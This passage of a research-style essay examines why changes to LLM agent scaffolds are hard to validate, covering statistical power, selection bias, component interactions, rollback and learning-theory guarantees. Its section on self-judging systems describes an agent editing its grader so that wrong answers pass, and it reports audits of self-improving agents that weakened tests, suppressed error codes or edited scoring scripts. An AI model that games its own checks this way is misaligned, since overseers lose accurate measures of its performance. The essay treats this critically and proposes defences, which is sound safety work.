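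*Self-Harness* used 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Running the original and final scaffolds on the other 400 would be an easy and decisive test of how much of Qwen3.5's 22-point gain remains on tasks that were not used to choose its edits.

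## Why a revision to a reasoning scaffold is hard to validate

Whether a developer adds a line to a prompt or an agent rewrites its own scaffold, a limited number of test results has to settle whether the change will help on future tasks. The cases so far suggest five reasons why that decision often goes wrong:

1. Nobody can read the effect of an edit from its text, so someone has to test it.
2. A test result holds for the model, the tasks and the other components present, so a later revision can void it.
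3. Useful gains are often no larger than the noise.
4. Choosing edits by their scores inflates their apparent gains.
5. A test suite detects only the harms that its tasks can reveal.

If all five premises hold, a higher score on a test of ordinary size is weak evidence of an improvement. A large enough test can overcome most of these problems, so the argument is mainly about the resources such a test requires. Each premise also has exceptions.

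### Predicting an effect from the text

In tests by Sclar and colleagues, removing two colons from a prompt changed a model's accuracy by 78 points, an effect that would be hard to predict from reading the prompt. The effects of larger edits are hardly more predictable. Starace registered four predictions about scaffolds in advance and clearly confirmed only one.

Language models don't predict the effects of their own edits well. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model saw four failures and wrote four new versions. In one set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every version on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of the rewrites, depending on the model and task, beat the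 instruction they were meant to replace. Using stronger models to write the new versions made little difference.

Some effects are predictable, though. A search tool will help an agent that has to answer questions about current events, and nobody needs a benchmark to justify removing a line of code that deletes the model's reasoning at every turn. In both cases people understand the mechanism, and the edit determines whether the model has information it can't replace. An instruction on how to reason or write is harder to judge, because it changes the model's text, which then influences every later step. Anthropic's staff worked with the 25-word limit for weeks before an evaluation linked it to a lower score.

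### Results that expire

In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested how expanding a scaffold affects performance on earlier tasks. They identified the tools, saved skills or specialist agents that each of 802 tasks required, then added these to the scaffold in stages, starting with the most widely used. At every stage, agents attempted both the new tasks and all the earlier ones. Everything the earlier tasks required remained available, yet performance on them fell by 12.1% as tools were added, 13.8% with skills and 46.4% with specialist agents. A team that tested only its newest additions would have missed these losses.

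Two edits that work separately can also fail together. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey with a small experiment, gives the example of a filter that shortens program output and a new check that looks for error messages in that output. The filter may cut off the message that the check has to read. Ruling out every such conflict would require testing every combination, and ten parts that can each be on or off have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

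This would be unnecessary if the effects were mostly additive, since ten separate tests would be enough and their results would stay valid. Additivity is plausible when parts do separate jobs. In the Kaggle competitions, dividing the work among several agents lowered scores by 8 to 10 points whether or not the agents had a log or a plan. Additivity is less plausible when parts draw on the same limited supply of tokens or turns, when two do the same job, or when one uses another's output. Standing instructions on planning, note-taking and reflection often overlap in all three ways. Scores near 100% can also rule out additivity in percentage points, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

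### How many tasks a small change requires

Suppose that an agent passes 70% of tasks and a revision lowers this to 67%. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, with separate tasks for each version, the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²
 ≈ 7.85 · (0.210 + 0.221) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

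A paired comparison needs far fewer. If the two versions get different results on a share q of the tasks and their pass rates differ by d, then

n ≈ 7.85 · q/d².

If the revision changes the outcome on 10% of the tasks (q = 10%), breaking 6.5% and fixing 3.5%, the test requires about 870 tasks, each attempted by both versions.

For many agents 10% is optimistic, because two runs of the same unchanged agent may disagree on more tasks than that. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on 37.4% of tasks. If the agent solves a task with probability p, and x = p(1 − p), then two runs disagree with probability 2x and five runs give mixed results with probability 5x(1 − x). Since x is at most 1/4, the 37.4% figure means that two runs of this agent must disagree on 15 to 20% of tasks on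 average. That raises the number of tasks needed to between 1,300 and 1,750, but the benchmark has only 500.

Running the same tasks repeatedly helps, but detecting small differences takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of each version, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. On 500 tasks, that is 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per version. Repeating the same tasks also leaves uncertainty about how the versions would compare on other tasks.

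Many experiments are much smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that when two coding agents on the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared versions of a research agent using ten runs of each, and reports 26 to 40% power to detect differences of 0.01 to 0.04 on its scale. Given its pooled standard deviation of 0.050, however, power that high is only possible for differences of about 0.03 to 0.04. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take nearly 400 runs per version. Power also falls quickly as effects shrink. The experiment planned in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) had 91% power to detect a 10-point effect but only 29% power to detect a 5-point effect.

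Testing a process that produces revisions costs even more, because the whole process has to run many times. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) let models revise their scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 in 27 independent series. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the experiment could reliably detect an average change only if it was about 6.4 points or larger. By the same calculation, detecting an average change of 3 points would take about 124 series. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more.

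Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect, a problem for which Jarmak cites Card and colleagues (2020). With 100 paired tasks and q = 10%, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so a difference must reach 6.2 points to be significant. A real loss of 3 points can therefore be significant only if the measured loss is at least twice as large.

Large effects are easy to detect. Shah and Kathrotia started with a very basic scaffold that solved 2 of 40 held-out tasks. A version revised one part at a time solved 16, a gain of about four standard errors. A version revised all at once solved 17, but 40 tasks are too few to show which of the two revised versions is more accurate. Developers tend to get gains this large early, when the scaffold still lacks something important. When Hu and Tang used the newer model Qwen3.5-4B, the first round of rewriting produced about 90 to 112% of the final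 gain, and later rounds added little.

Results on formatting and on tasks near the maximum score suggest that capable models may be less sensitive to such changes, although Claude Opus 4.7 still had one of the largest gaps between scaffolds on harder tasks. Lower sensitivity limits the damage from a bad edit but also makes that damage harder to detect. If the effect is half as large, detecting it takes four times as many tasks for the same q. A developer can't always ignore losses too small to detect, because twenty revisions that each lower the score by half a point together lower it by ten points.

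### The apparent gain of the best edit

Suppose that a developer tries 20 worthless edits and measures the gain from each with independent noise of 5 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best edit will appear to gain

1.87 × 5 ≈ 9 points.

In practice the errors are not fully independent. If the old version happened to do badly on the test, all 20 edits look better by the same amount, but this doesn't change which edit scores highest. Hu and Tang found that 44 to 60% of the noise variance was specific to each candidate. At that rate, choosing the best of 20 would inflate the chosen edit's measured gain by 6 or 7 points.

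Real edits also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let the true effects of edits have mean μ and standard deviation s, and let e be the standard deviation of the noise. With independent errors, an edit that appears to gain g has an expected true effect of

μ + s²/(s² + e²) · (g − μ).

If a typical edit loses 3 points (μ = −3), with s = 3 and e = 5, an edit has to appear to gain more than 8.3 points for its expected true effect to be positive.

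In Hu and Tang's tests, loops that chose among rewrites using the same 16 questions throughout ended with scores on those questions 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The gap persisted when the starting instruction was already good. In that case, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, while accuracy on new questions fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. Hu and Tang tested instructions for short questions, not agents.

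Trying more versions of one system can also make it look better than another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two equally good systems and reported the best score among several versions of each. The second system always had three versions. The first system's score was inflated by 1.5 points when it also had three versions, and by 4.0 points when it had 50.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out, however, that someone who only has to choose an option just needs to pick the best one. If the best edit still ranks first, an exaggerated estimate of its gain does no harm. GEPA, one of the prompt optimisers that Hu and Tang tested, reported a gain of 38.8 points on classifying questions. The real gain was 19.2 points, so a developer who kept the result would still have been right.

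The reply works when one of the edits must be adopted. It fails when the old version can be kept and most edits are harmful. It also fails when someone uses the inflated number, for example to justify an agent that costs twice as much to run, or as the score that the next edit has to beat.

### Harms that the tests leave out

A random sample of real requests includes each kind about as often as it occurs. If a revision breaks only one request in a thousand, a sample of 870 has a 42% chance of containing no broken requests. Even if it contains a few, they hardly change the average. Ordinary test questions could miss both Anthropic's bug in resumed sessions and the effect of xAI's old instructions in hateful threads.

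Scoring each kind of task separately makes such losses easier to see but makes false alarms more likely. With 20 kinds of task and a 5% significance level for each, at least one harmless difference will look significant 64% of the time if the tests are independent. Lowering the level for each kind to 0.25% removes most of these false alarms, but detecting a 3-point loss with q = 10% then takes about 1,660 tasks of each kind, or 33,000 in total.

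A known harm is much easier to test for. One script that reopens a session after an hour would have caught Anthropic's bug, because the bug occurred every time. But a test suite built from complaints gains each test only after a revision has already caused harm.

### What the remedies buy and cost

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated paired runs | Less noise between runs | About 4,500 attempts per version to detect 2 points on 500 tasks |
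| Sampled paraphrases | A result that doesn't depend on one wording | Writing the paraphrases and checking their meaning |
| Fractional factorial design | The main effects of many parts at once | Some interactions remain mixed together |
| Fresh held-out tasks | A final estimate free of selection bias | New tasks after each round of choices |
| Re-testing old edits | Finds parts that no longer help | 11 versions for ten parts, or 9,570 attempts on 870 tasks |

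Testing *sampled paraphrases* matters when someone claims that an instruction works in general. Suppose that rewording an instruction typically moves its score by 2 points. If two instructions are compared using one wording of each, the choice of wording adds an error of about 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points, which adding tasks doesn't reduce. Using eight wordings of each would reduce this error to 1 point, and the tester can divide the same tasks among them. A developer who will release one exact text can test only that text, but the result may not hold after the next rewording.

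A *fractional factorial design* tests a carefully chosen share of the combinations. With planning, memory and reflection, for instance, one can test four versions instead of eight: each part alone, and all three together. The estimated effect of reflection is the average score of the two versions that have it minus the average of the two that don't. Take the invented pass rates from the first section, which were 40% for the bare agent, 50% with planning, 46% with memory and 44% with both, and suppose that reflection does nothing at all. The estimate is then

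(40 + 44)/2 − (50 + 46)/2 = −6.

The tester would blame reflection for a conflict between planning and memory, because reflection is present in exactly those versions where planning and memory are both present or both absent. Statisticians call this *aliasing*, and larger designs reduce it. For ten parts, a standard 16-version design mixes main effects with interactions between pairs. A 32-version design separates main effects from those interactions, and a 128-version design also separates the 45 pairwise interactions from one another. All of these designs assume that interactions among three or more parts are small.

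These designs are efficient because every version contributes to every estimate. Running 55 tasks in each of 32 versions takes 1,760 attempts, about as many as one paired comparison on 870 tasks. If most of the disagreement between versions is random, these attempts measure all ten main effects about as precisely as the paired comparison measures one. However, the estimates come from only 55 different tasks. Each main effect is also an average over many scaffolds, so the winning combination still needs its own test. Parts the agent can't work without, such as its tools, should stay on in every version, because the half of the attempts run without them would fail and reveal nothing about the other parts.

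Testing on *fresh held-out tasks* can use a small share of the budget. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that played no part in the selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the 16-question loop had available for scoring candidates. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is accurate enough to expose a badly inflated claim, but confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

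Re-testing old edits is most useful after changing the model or adding a lot to the scaffold. Anthropic's removal of 80% of its system prompt suggests how many instructions can remain after they stop being useful. Removing parts one at a time can still miss duplicates.

Accepting only statistically significant edits blocked real improvements in Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 questions, an edit can pass a one-sided test at the 5% level only if it fixes at least five more questions than it breaks, a net gain of 31 points. On a question-classification task, two models each gained roughly 14 points when the higher-scoring version was always kept, and requiring significance lost 7.4 and 12.3 of those points. How much evidence to require depends on the decision. A developer can adopt an edit that is easy to make and reverse on weak evidence, but should not then report the score used to select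 it as the size of the improvement.

### Rollback, and systems that judge their own revisions

Many developers accept these risks because they can undo a bad revision. Rollback limits the damage if they notice the harm soon and the old version can resume where it left off. Anthropic withdrew its length limit after four days.

Restoring an old prompt doesn't recall an email that the agent sent or correct the notes it saved in its memory. A single old edit is also hard to remove. If a developer deletes the third of ten edits, the remaining nine form a combination that nobody has tested. Restoring the version from before the third edit avoids this, but discards every good edit made since.

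Rollback helps least when the revised system also judges the next revision. Suppose that an agent is right on 70% of tasks, a language model grades its answers perfectly, and the agent can edit the grader's instructions. One revision leads the grader to accept a fifth of all wrong answers. The next lowers the agent's true accuracy to 67%, but the measured score is

67 + 33/5 = 73.6%.

The revised version scores higher than the stored 70%, so it looks like an improvement and nothing triggers a rollback. Regrading the old version with the new grader would give 76%, showing that the revision made the agent worse. Regrading can still miss a loss if the grader gives long explanations too much credit and the latest revision makes the agent explain at length.

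Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests, suppressed error codes or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change. They recommend keeping graders and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. They warn that stored scores go out of date when safety rules become stricter, so an unsafe old version can survive in an archive unless someone tests it again. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one model rewrites both its scaffold and its strategy for rewriting the scaffold, but does not control the top layer of code, the evaluation signals or the division of tasks. The model therefore cannot change the grader, but it can still exploit any mistakes the grader already makes.

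### A guarantee for systems of bounded complexity

Learning theory offers a guarantee under strict conditions. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers every predictor that a self-modifying learner could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. It measures the complexity of this reachable set by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of examples that the predictors can label in every possible way.

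Their theorem concerns *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". A set of predictors is PAC learnable if, with enough examples, a learner will very probably come close to the best predictor in the set, whatever distribution the examples come from. According to the theorem, this guarantee holds after self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of the whole reachable set is finite. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because versions with finite VC dimension can together form a set whose VC dimension is infinite.

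They turn this into the Two-Gate rule, which accepts a revision only if it meets two conditions. The revised version must belong to a set of limited complexity fixed beforehand, and it must lower the error on a validation set by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap expected between validation error and true error for any version in the fixed set, and τ is the improvement the developer wants. The ε is doubled because validation may understate the new version's error and overstate the old version's. With high probability, every accepted revision then lowers the true error by at least τ, even if the same validation tasks are reused for any number of revisions.

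For a finite set of M systems and n validation tasks, a standard bound gives

ε = sqrt(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Let M be the 1,024 combinations of ten parts and δ be 5%. With 1,000 tasks, ε is 7.3 points, so a revision has to gain at least 14.6 points. Accepting gains of 3 points would take about 23,600 tasks. If the agent can instead write any prompt of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the reachable set is still finite, but the same standard would take about 12.8 million tasks. A finite limit on complexity is therefore far from enough to make the guarantee useful.

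The guarantee also depends on assumptions that agents often break:

- The training and validation tasks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the loss is bounded, as it is when a task counts as a pass or a fail.
- Nobody uses the validation results to choose the set of permitted systems or the thresholds. If those results also shape the proposed edits, Wang, Dorchen and Jin call for fresh validation tasks or a special method for reusing the old ones.
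- Within each permitted class, the learner picks the predictor that fits the training data best.
- The complexity limit covers all the parts that can change together, since separate limits on prompts, tools and memory may not limit their combinations.
- The rule for accepting revisions stays fixed, or every change to it preserves the same limit.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the last condition "gate integrity" and do not claim to have solved the problem of keeping the gate itself trustworthy. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a system outside the limit may still improve, just as large neural networks often do well on new data without such a guarantee. But its developers have to show the improvement with tests.
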